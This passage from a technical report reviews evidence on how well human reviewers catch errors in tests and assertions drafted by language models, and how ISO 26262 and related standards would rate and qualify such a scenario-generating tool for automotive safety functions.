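*AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* reports that one tool for control-unit requirements cut the effort per test case from about 24 hours to 5 minutes. That tool extracts information with fixed rules rather than a language model, and 24 hours is far above the other estimates for one test case, so the figure is weak evidence of what a carmaker would save on review.

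Outside the car industry, *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) compares people who had 60 minutes to write tests for a program. The 30 participants with a language model produced 59.3 tests on average, against 27.1 in an earlier group that worked by hand, and the model-assisted tests covered more branches of the code. But the two groups took part in different studies, so other differences between them may have contributed to these results. One participant submitted 321 tests, about one every 11 seconds, which leaves too little time to read them. For a safety function, a reviewer would have to do that reading instead.

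*Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements* (2025) reports a better-designed study, though with only five people. Each person turned two similar texts into use case models, one by hand and one with a language model, so their two times could be compared. With the model, they were about 60% faster and found more of the elements in the reference solution. A carmaker could repeat this with test scenarios in a few days. It would have to measure the time until the reviewer approves the test, and it could plant faults to check whether the tests produced faster are also good enough.

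## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

A reviewer may rate a draft highly and still miss its errors, as happened with published drafts that passed manual validation. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers have to know which errors a draft contains, usually because they planted them. In most studies of drafted tests, researchers only ask people for their opinions. In *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, people rated tests for 52 use cases without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The human-written tests scored 4.04 for completeness, GPT-4o's 3.91 and Llama 3.1's 3.61. These scores show which tests people preferred, but not how many missing cases they failed to notice.

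### Ratings of scenarios drafted from food-safety law

Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, collected opinions on drafts written in Gherkin, a notation that several automotive pipelines also use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each converted 30 provisions of food-safety law, producing 60 drafts. Ten students at the University of Ottawa, from senior undergraduates to final-year doctoral students, rated 12 drafts each, giving two assessments per draft and 120 in total.

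| Criterion | Highest rating | Second-highest | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 90 | 24 | 6 |
| Completeness | 90 | 23 | 7 |
| Clarity | 108 | 12 | 0 |
| One purpose per scenario | 98 | 14 | 8 |
| Time saved (the rater's estimate) | 81 | 29 | 10 |

Hassani and colleagues report that 94% of the completeness ratings were in the top two categories. But the second-highest rating means the draft has minor omissions, so the raters noticed something missing in 30 of the 120 assessments. The raters also wrote 64 comments about possible problems. Their comments on completeness were mostly about missing steps (13 comments) and entire missing requirements (8). Of the 30 comments on relevance, 16 were about off-topic or invented content.

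The paper tests whether one of the two raters of each draft was systematically stricter, and finds no reliable difference. This does not show that the raters agreed, because two raters who disagreed about every draft would give the same result if each was the stricter one half the time. The raters' yes-or-no judgments of whether a draft could work in practice give a little direct evidence about agreement. At least one rater judged three of the drafts implausible, but both raters did so for only one of those three.

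One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The draft had the liquid brought to 20 °C and added a warning message for any other temperature. Both raters objected to the warning, which the law does not mention. In the published comments, only one also questioned bringing the liquid to 20 °C, when the inspector could instead calculate its volume at that temperature.

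Nobody had established the correct Gherkin for each provision, so the study cannot show what share of the errors the raters found. Its list of errors applies to vehicles better than its ratings do, because regulations for cars also have long clauses, exceptions and cross-references that a model can omit. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the greatest risk because a system can pass its tests and still break the rule, and because reviewers expect invented content and notice it more easily. The ratings apply less well because the students judged only text, with no signals, timers or test code to check, and knew more about software than about food safety. A reviewer at a carmaker may know the function much better but has to look for mistakes in more places.

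### Experiments with known errors

The closest evidence on wrong oracles comes from ordinary software. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge ten assertions each that older GPT models had written for short functions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result is right, so it serves as the oracle of a small test.

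The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about as many as they would have caught by tossing a coin. They rated their confidence the same in both cases, at about 4 out of 5, and more experienced programmers did no better. For a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, 92% recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% noticed that the wrong one could fail if a list contained the same element twice.

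If reviewers performed like these programmers on 100 drafted tests, 20 of them wrong, they would accept 59 of the 80 correct tests and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 15% of the accepted tests would then be wrong, compared with 20% before the review. If only 2 of the 100 tests were wrong, the reviewers would catch one of them and reject 26 correct tests. The experiment used equal numbers of correct and wrong assertions, so reviewers may behave differently when errors are this rare.

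*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a second experiment. The researchers planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to wrong logic, in 12 small programs and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers with industrial experience.

| What the developer started with | Planted problems found (median) |
|---|---|
| Only the program | 50% |
| The program and a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 50% |
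| The program and a complete list of the planted problems, presented as an automatic review | 100% |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. They mostly commented on the lines that ChatGPT had picked out. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers who worked alone. ChatGPT missed a serious fault, a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. Starting from a review saved no time, even when it listed every planted problem, because the developers still had to understand and check each comment.

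Reviewers also have to find weaknesses in the requirement a draft is based on. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 students inspect requirements for two video games, one set with ChatGPT and the other without. The sets contained 21 and 19 known weaknesses, such as ambiguous wording and contradictory numbers. With ChatGPT, the students took just as long, and their F1 score for finding weaknesses was about 8% lower. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT made the inspections worse, but the study found no sign that it helped.

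The order of the sessions also seemed to matter. Students who first worked without ChatGPT improved by about 12% in the second session, while those who started with it improved by about 7%. A carmaker training new reviewers could therefore have them inspect some requirements unaided before they use a model.

In the first two experiments, people found about half of the known errors. The material was short and needed little specialist knowledge. To understand a vehicle test, a reviewer has to read a requirement, a scenario, signal names and code together, which should make errors harder to find. However, an engineer who knows the function has an advantage that these participants lacked.

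### Why reviewers accept wrong drafts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a wait of 50 minutes because the draft contains it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the machine did not point out, such as a missing test for a low battery. The developers who kept to ChatGPT's lines were prone to errors of omission. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a practitioner worried that reviewers would assume "the bot would have written it" if there were any other issue.

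The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Reviewers of test code are also tempted to accept wrong suggestions, because a correction can take many minutes while approval takes seconds.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who knew little about the task and had little stake in it. When experts did realistic work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. Test engineers may therefore be less susceptible than the average participant, especially if they are accountable for the result.

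Some people are biased against machines instead. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four security flaws. They then told participants that a person had written one repair and a model the other, although models had written both. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human-written repair. Hiding a draft's origin would remove this influence but also stop reviewers from looking for errors typical of models.

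In the comparison of tests for 52 use cases, the models' tests were slightly easier to read than the human-written ones, but the human-written tests scored highest for correctness. Readability is therefore not a good reason to review a draft more quickly.

Plain-language explanations can also mislead. Kaufman and Murali added comments to many of the assertions to explain what the code checks. Accurate comments did not improve the programmers' judgment. When a comment left out part of what the assertion checked, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without any comment. That difference could be due to chance, but confidence also rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, and that increase is less likely to be due to chance. A line of Gherkin, such as the vague one about battery limits in *Req2Road*, can mislead in the same way, since it describes code that the reviewer may never open.

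Kaufman and Murali limited each session to ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after ten. A set of 36 requirements needs at least 36 scenarios, so a reviewer should probably review them over several sittings.

Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. A reviewer in a hurry may stop before reaching the error. In the experiment by Broccia and colleagues, however, students who took longer scored lower, perhaps because they found the task harder. Neither experiment varied the time allowed, so we can only guess how a deadline would affect reviewers.

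Reviewers outside the laboratory may be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public software projects of 224 organisations. By June 2026, human review comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Better code or larger changes could also explain part of the fall.

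### Giving reviewers a list of error types

A list of error types can direct reviewers to errors they would not think to look for. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* with ten experts recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. The study examined models' answers to questions about scientific papers and did not involve tests or vehicles.

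Each expert wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, and Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, answered them. The experts first reviewed the answers in their own way, thinking aloud. They then checked the answers again using 34 questions about particular types of error. The second column of numbers appears to count only errors they had not found in the first review.

| Error in the answer | Experts who noted it unaided | Experts who noted it with the list |
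|---|---|---|
| Misreading of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Main point missing | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The figure of eight for citations is uncertain because the paper's text names only five experts. Either way, the list helped most with an error that anyone can find by looking up a source, though few had thought to do so. The experts noticed without help that the model had misread their own work.

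The study had no control group that simply reviewed the answers a second time, so some of the gain may come from the second look. The experts found the 34 questions tiring. A list for vehicle tests should therefore be short and leave out anything a program can check, such as whether a signal exists. Useful questions would be "Does the test itself do what the car is supposed to do?" and "Which condition in the requirement has no test?"

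### The case for starting from a draft

Supporters of drafting argue that when a model does the routine work, engineers have more attention for difficult cases. The best support comes from *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, whose participants had an hour to find defects in a program. The 30 participants with a language model found an average of 6.5 of the 38 known defects, and one of them found none. An earlier group of 48 who worked by hand found an average of 3.7, and seven of them found none.

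The participants with a model also wrote more false alarms, which are tests that fail although the program is correct. They wrote 5.1 each, compared with 2.7 in the earlier group, because they wrote more tests overall. The share of tests that were false alarms was similar, about 9% compared with 10%. One participant wrote 31 tests that covered none of the program because they tested similar parts of Java's standard library instead. A vehicle test that uses the valid name of the wrong signal has the same kind of error.

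The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. The earlier group took part in a study published in 2012, and participants in the new study could withhold their results, which weaker testers had more reason to do.

Drafts can also remind people of things they forgot. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared their own requirements with a model's revisions. In 43% of the 130 comparisons, they felt that the revision correctly added something they had not mentioned. This is an advantage because people find it hard to notice what is missing from their own text, but the figure is based on the participants' opinions.

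The testing result is more convincing, but it comes from a different task. The participants had a faulty program to run, and a failing test gave them a reason to investigate. A reviewer who reads a draft before the function exists has no such signal. In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers with ChatGPT's help reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they had no spare time for harder questions. A draft is therefore more likely to free engineers' attention when they can run it early against a version of the function than when they only read it.

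### Estimating how many errors remain

A company can measure its own reviewers by seeding, which means planting known errors in the drafts before the review. This differs from mutation testing, where engineers plant faults in the tested function. The share of planted errors that the reviewer finds serves as an estimate of the share of real errors found:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

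If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 75%. If the same reviewer finds 30 real errors, about 30 / 0.75 = 40 existed, and 10 remain.

This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, that the reviewer cannot tell them apart, and that all 30 reported errors are genuine. If the planted errors were easier to find and the reviewer found only half of the real ones, there were 60 real errors and 30 remain. Even if these assumptions hold, a reviewer with a true detection rate anywhere from about 53% to 89% could plausibly find 15 of the 20 planted errors, so between 4 and 27 real errors could remain.

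Planting several types of error shows which types a reviewer tends to miss. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses 30 programs and texts written by a model, each with five planted errors such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. The reviewers were models, but the same design works for people. A carmaker could take its planted errors from corrections to earlier drafts, for example by moving the climate control back from the Then step to the When step. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the tests go into use, including those the reviewer missed.

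Another method needs no planted errors, only two people who review the same drafts separately:

errors in total ≈ found by A × found by B / found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 24 errors and reviewer B finds 20, including 16 that A also found. A found 16 of the 20 errors that B found, which suggests that A detects 80% of errors. If the 24 errors A found are 80% of the total, there were about 30 errors. Together the reviewers found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different errors, so about 2 remain undetected.

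This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently, that all errors are about equally easy to find, and that every reported error is genuine. Reviewers with the same training tend to notice and miss the same errors, which violates the second assumption. Suppose the drafts contained 40 errors, but 10 of them were in test code that neither reviewer could read. The two could still find 24 and 20 of the other 30, with 16 in common. The estimate would again be 30 errors in total and 2 remaining, when 12 actually remain.

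Reviewers who specialise in different things can have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If one mainly reads scenarios and the other mainly reads code, they find few of the same errors. Such a pair may well be better at finding errors, even though the estimate is less reliable.

Neither method can detect a misunderstanding that everybody shares. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) reports that two doctoral students independently judged 300 generated test inputs, and cautions that their agreement does not prove that a shared interpretation is correct. If both reviewers of the climate control scenario read the five minutes as a waiting time when the requirements engineer meant a deadline, neither reports an error and the estimate does not change.

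### Ways to improve the review

The evidence for most improvements comes from other kinds of work, so a carmaker would have to try them on its own drafts, preferably with planted errors.

| Change to the review | Evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Write the expected result before seeing the draft | In other fields, people who decide before seeing a machine's advice rely on it less | Takes time for every requirement |
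| Use a short list of error types | Experts found more invented citations in scientific answers | Tiring if long; the study had no control group |
| Show an automatic review only after the person's own | Suggested after the code review experiment, but not tested there | The person may still accept the additions too readily |
| Add an explanation by the model | No benefit for judging assertions | A vague explanation can raise confidence without improving judgment |
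| Have a second person review separately | Gives an estimate of the remaining errors | Doubles the review time; both may share a misreading |

Writing the expected result first looks the most promising for safety-critical tests, because it targets the oracle. For the climate control requirement, a reviewer might note: "Off at 4 minutes 59 seconds, on at 5 minutes 1 second, and the car must switch it on." With this note, it is hard to miss that the September 2025 draft never checks the climate control, that its code never waits five minutes, and that the test, rather than the car, switches the climate control on.

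If two people write their notes separately, differences between the notes can also reveal an ambiguous requirement before anyone discusses the draft. But deciding the expected result is a large part of the work the model was supposed to save. A team could therefore use this method only for the requirements with the highest safety levels and use a list for the rest.

The way people read a draft affects how well they judge it, too. Kaufman and Murali also had ten programmers think aloud while judging five assertions each. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Many looked for a counterexample, but mostly after they already suspected a mistake.

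Reviewers can routinely check a test with a counterexample by choosing one faulty car that should fail the test and following it through line by line. For the climate control requirement, an obvious choice is a car that never starts the climate control.

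## What do safety standards require of tests drafted by a model?

Under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which still applies, a test drafted by a language model has to meet the same rules as a test written by anyone else. The model itself falls under the rules for software tools that engineers use during development. The standard has no rules specifically for language models.

The standard is not a law, and a carmaker doesn't have to follow it to get a car approved. But ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, concludes that companies have to comply. Most contracts with electronics suppliers require it, and German law can make a carmaker pay for damage if the carmaker cannot prove that it used state-of-the-art methods. Companies must comply whenever people could get hurt, including in test vehicles, but usually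 not for laboratory samples. A team can therefore try drafted scenarios in simulation quite freely, as long as it doesn't use the results to justify a release.

### Rules for every test

Part 8 of the standard divides verification into planning, specification, and execution with evaluation (ISO, 2018). A test case specification must include an identifier, the version of the item under test, the preconditions, the inputs with their timing, and the expected behaviour with its tolerances. The hand-written climate control scenario used a guessed margin of one second. Under this rule, the team must find out how far off the timer is allowed to be and record that tolerance.

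Fraunhofer IESE based its prompt for drafting tests on the attributes that ISO 26262 gives for a test case. But a draft can have all of these attributes and still be wrong, as happened with the September 2025 scenario for the child presence function.

Part 6, on software, covers the choice of test cases. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 methods in this part, from coding rules to tests. Four of them are for deriving tests of software units:

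| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B to D |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the requirements | ++ | ++ |
| Equivalence classes | + | ++ |
| Boundary values | + | ++ |
| Error guessing, based on experience | + | + |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended" and one means "recommended". The four methods are alternatives, so a team chooses a suitable combination and justifies it. It may also use a method that is not in the table, such as asking a language model for tests, but then it has to explain why the resulting tests are adequate. The easiest way is to show that they contain what the listed methods would have produced. By that measure, Bosch's lane assist specification would fall short because it has no boundary values.

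ISO 26262 also requires traceability between requirements, implementation and verification. The engineering software company itemis warns that if these links aren't maintained, gaps in the evidence may stay hidden until a safety assessor finds them.

ZVEI describes three roles in checking the work. Reviewers, typically project members other than the author, examine each document or piece of software. Auditors, for example from the quality department, check whether the team follows its planned process. The safety assessor judges whether the product is safe enough, typically relying on the reviews and audits. The higher the ASIL, the more independent of the development team the assessor must be. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent in management, resources and responsibility for the release.

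It is not obvious who counts as the author when a model drafts a test. If a developer prompts the model, corrects the scenario and approves it, the cautious reading is that the developer is the author and someone else must still review the test. The 7 to 28 minutes per requirement that Zyberaj and colleagues recorded for review and correction could then count as authoring time, and an independent review would take additional time.

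### Automotive SPICE

Automotive SPICE is a model that carmakers use to rate how well suppliers develop software and systems. It does not rate the safety of the product. Version 4.0, which the German car industry association VDA published in 2023, has three processes for software verification. SWE.4 covers single units, SWE.5 covers components and their integration, and SWE.6 covers checking the complete software against its requirements. Version 3.1 calls SWE.6 "software qualification test", so a contract or paper that mentions the process should state the version.

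For SWE.6, a team specifies its tests and other verification measures with criteria for passing and failing. It then selects the measures for a release, carries them out, links them to the requirements in both directions, and reports the results. These requirements are the same whether a person or a model drafted the test. A draft with a vague oracle would be inadequate because it has no usable criterion for passing.

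However, Zyberaj and colleagues note that test planning in the industry often remains inconsistent and manual despite Automotive SPICE, a recognised process model.

### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

The tool rules are also in part 8. They apply to test tools as well as compilers and code generators, according to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*. Engineers rate each use of a tool by its impact and by the chance of catching the tool's errors.

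Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunction could introduce a fault into the product or leave an existing one undetected. TI1 is for tools that demonstrably can do neither, and TI2 is for all others. Tool error detection (TD) concerns how likely it is that the team will prevent or notice the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials* gives the three levels as high confidence (TD1), medium confidence (TD2) and everything else (TD3). The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

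| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Only tools at TCL2 or TCL3 need qualification. The name "tool confidence level" is confusing because the level indicates how much confidence the tool needs, not how much it deserves. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* warns that TCL1 is not "better". At TCL1, people must not rely on the tool and have to verify everything it produces.

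ZVEI gives some worked examples, all with TI2:

| Tool | Possible malfunction | Safeguard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator | Produces wrong code | None | TD3, TCL3 |
| Code generator | Produces wrong code | Full verification by tests, reviews and code analysis | TD1, TCL1 |
| Code generator | Produces wrong code | A second generator, with a comparison of the results | TD1, TCL1 |
| Code analysis tool | Misses an error it should find | None, and other tests do not look for this kind of error | TD3, TCL3 |

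A scenario generator is more like the code analysis tool than the code generator. Tests can catch wrong code, but there may be no later step that catches a missing test or one that checks the wrong thing. Using a second generator as a safeguard also works less well with language models. ZVEI considers it unlikely that two code generators fail in the same way, but two language models can easily misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

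If a tool ends up at TCL2 or TCL3, the company can add safeguards until the rating drops to TCL1, or it can qualify the tool. The standard has four qualification methods. For a tool at TCL3, it recommends them as follows:

| Method | What the company has to show | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | The tool has worked well in comparable earlier use | ++ | + |
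| Evaluation of the development process | The tool's maker followed a suitable process | ++ | + |
| Validation | Tests show that the tool meets its own requirements | + | ++ |
| Development to a safety standard | The maker built the tool like safety-related software | + | ++ |

The company that uses the tool is responsible for qualifying it. The tool's maker can help by supplying a kit of documents and test reports, but *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that a qualification is tied to a specific application. Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, lists what the company must specify when planning to use a tool: its identity, configuration, use case and environment, the highest ASIL involved, and the qualification methods. For a scenario generator, the configuration would reasonably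 include the model's settings, the prompt and the documents available for retrieval.

### One scenario generator, two ratings

Suppose a carmaker uses a language model to draft test scenarios for the child presence function. A wrong draft can cause the tests to miss a fault, although it cannot change the car's software by itself. This is enough to classify the model as TI2, so its rating depends entirely on error detection.

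Both cases use the same model, prompt and drafts. In the first, a qualified person who did not write the test compares every draft and its code with the requirement. If the company has good reason to trust this review, it can claim TD1, which puts the generator at TCL1, and the generator needs no qualification. In the second, the reviewer checks one draft in five, and the others go straight to the test bench. Most errors would get through, so the rating is TD3 and the generator is at TCL3.

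But checking every draft is not enough for TD1 if the reviewer misses many errors. The table assumes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong.

| Drafts reviewed | Share of errors the reviewer notices | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts left | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 95 | 5 | TD1, TCL1 |
| All | 50% | 50 | 50 | TD3, TCL3 |
| One in five | 95% | 19 | 81 | TD3, TCL3 |

The ratings in the last column are judgments because the standard gives no percentages for high or medium confidence. The second row could arguably be rated TD2, but hardly TD1. The 50% in that row is close to the share of known errors that people found in experiments with ordinary software.

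The company could improve the rating in the second row by adding mutation testing. If it exposed 80% of the wrong drafts that the reviewers missed, 10 would remain instead of 50. ZVEI warns that a change in the process, such as removing a redundant tool, can invalidate the argument for a rating. Because the better rating would depend on the mutation tests, a company that later dropped them would have to rate the generator again.

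### Does full review make qualification unnecessary?

Validas, which sells tool qualification, supports the first position in general terms, saying that a tool needs no qualification if people verify everything it produces. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* describes the same choice between verifying output manually and qualifying the tool. On this view, a scenario generator helps with drafting, and the reviewer is responsible for the approved test. Some products fit this approach. Vector, which makes test software, designed its 2026 test generator so that people review the drafts, according to eeNews Europe's *VectorCAST 2026 adds AI-driven test creation for safety-critical software*.

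*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a variant that relies much less on people. Every AI tool in the development process would be classified, and conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage would catch its errors, leaving only a few human interventions. Slotosch, who is also from Validas, describes the idea as mainly theoretical. A weakness for drafted tests is that code coverage does not check the oracle.

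Opponents of this view argue that nobody has shown human review to be reliable enough, and that the usual qualification methods do not suit language models. They stress different parts of this argument. LHP, an engineering consultancy, wants companies to treat the whole AI workflow as a tool and evaluate it under the standard before they assume TCL1. For some combinations of ASIL and development stage, LHP would not use AI until the tool has been qualified at TCL3. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) call language models a significant source of development risk if companies use them without safeguards. They warn that engineers may trust the tools too much or reject them without good reason.

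In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, NVIDIA engineers Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) list automation bias and complacency among the risks. They also write that the lack of reproducibility conflicts with what ISO 26262 expects of safety-critical activities. They want companies to start with AI that reviews people's work, and to add AI that generates work only once its reviews are dependable.

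Their own tool checks software requirements for NVIDIA's vehicle operating system, and they expect it to reach TCL1, with TI2 and TD1, partly because it cannot edit a requirement and five of its eight processing steps contain no AI. They also tune it to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and nobody may use its findings as the only evidence that a requirement is adequate. These are sensible safeguards, but TD1 still depends partly on engineers continuing to review the requirements carefully, and the complacency that Di Miscio and Saracino warn about would weaken that review. The TCL1 rating is also the tool developers' own expectation, not an independent assessor's verdict.

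If a company cannot claim TCL1, it has to qualify the generator, and each of the four methods is difficult to apply to a language model:

- **Confidence from use** counts only for the version in question. If a company switches to a new model every few months, it has to start collecting evidence again each time.
- **The two methods that concern development** require evidence of how the maker built the tool. A carmaker that rents a general-purpose model is unlikely to get this evidence, and the maker probably did not follow a safety standard.
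- **Validation** is the most practical method, but its results are hard to generalise. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, while a language model may not, and every new requirement is a new input.

If a company validates a model by checking 300 randomly chosen drafts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 50 wrong tests in a project with 5,000 drafts. The company would also have to repeat the validation after changing the model, the prompt or the kind of requirement.

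A company can avoid some of these problems by running an open model on its own computers with a fixed version and fixed settings. The model's maker then cannot replace it without notice, and the drafts vary much less, although the same mistakes also recur.

Model changes are also a problem for the first position. A newer model may make fewer errors, but they may be harder to notice, so reviewers who caught 95% of the old model's errors could catch a smaller share of the new one's.

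Full review can justify TCL1 if the company has measured how many errors its reviewers catch, for example by planting errors in the drafts, and repeats the measurement when the drafts change. Without this measurement, TD1 is only an assumption. ZVEI writes that compliance requires evidence, not just verbal statements. Zyberaj and colleagues leave the qualification of their pipeline to future work.

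### AI in the vehicle and AI in development

Several other standards deal with AI or driver assistance, but they mostly concern functions that run in the car, such as a camera system that uses AI to recognise a child. A language model that drafts tests for that system is a development tool, even if both use similar technology.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction because a function is not good enough for the situation, such as when low sun prevents a working camera from recognising lane markings. The standard therefore affects which situations a team has to test, whether or not a model drafts the scenarios. According to Ansys, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on building AI into road vehicles and complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It matters for drafted tests mainly when the function under test contains AI. Neither document helps much with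 rating the model that drafts the tests. Model Engineering Solutions' *Tool management for compliance* finds that standards related to ISO 26262 often give little detailed guidance on managing tools.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which ISO/IEC (2024) wrote for safety-related systems in general, covers both uses of AI. It classifies them by usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
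| A1 and A2 | Part of the safety-related system |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the system |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Kept separate, so that it cannot affect the safety function |

Levels A and B each have two parts, depending on whether the function can make automated decisions. A scenario generator belongs in level B. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, and class II needs additional methods. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III.

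If an assessor put a language model in class III, the report would provide no requirements for using it in development. The report would not forbid this use, because it is a technical report and its classification is only an example. It also has no separate level for tools whose output people check in full, so it does not settle the dispute over full review.

Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, may be more useful. The series' scope includes AI for designing, developing and verifying safety-related functions, according to BSI, the British standards body. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, points to an appendix in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The series is not finished. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

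Aviation is working on the same questions. ELISA lists the third issue of a concept paper on AI by EASA, the European aviation regulator, which is open for comments in 2026, and a joint European and American standard planned for the end of the year. Neither applies to cars, but both could give carmakers and assessors ideas.

### The third edition of ISO 26262

The third edition of ISO 26262 is still a draft. ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on part 8 on 14 October 2026, so voting continues into January 2027. The draft's scope still includes verification and confidence in software tools but does not mention AI. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions, a company that certifies products, expected the new edition to include updates for artificial intelligence and to be published no earlier than 2027.

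The draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears. A carmaker that starts developing a child presence function now can therefore expect to work under the 2018 edition, unless a contract requires otherwise.

### AI4SDV

The European research project AI4SDV aims to build an open set of AI tools for developing vehicle software and assuring its safety. It runs from September 2026 to October 2029 with EU funding, according to *AI4SDV*, a project page from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart. Its more than 50 partners include Mercedes-Benz Tech Innovation, Valeo, Infineon, dSPACE and the VDA.

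The project expects AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks in the long term, and aims to reduce the number of errors in the first complete versions of functions by more than 30%. Both figures are goals, and the project has only just begun. They come from idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), a press release of 28 October that gives no baseline for the error reduction.

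Fraunhofer IESE, whose part is the closest to the dispute over tool qualification, is investigating how engineers can review and correct AI-generated results. It is also studying how AI can extract safety-relevant knowledge from standards, analyse the effects of changes, and link safety cases, the structured arguments that a product is safe. Jan Reich, who heads its safety engineering department, argues that faster development is of little use if the safety case takes months to catch up.

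AI4SDV plans to generate both code and tests, which affects the tool ratings. In ZVEI's example, an unqualified code generator can stay at TCL1 because tests and reviews fully verify its code. If a language model also drafts those tests, the code generator's rating depends on how well people or other checks catch errors in the drafts. A team that uses both tools therefore has to rate them together.
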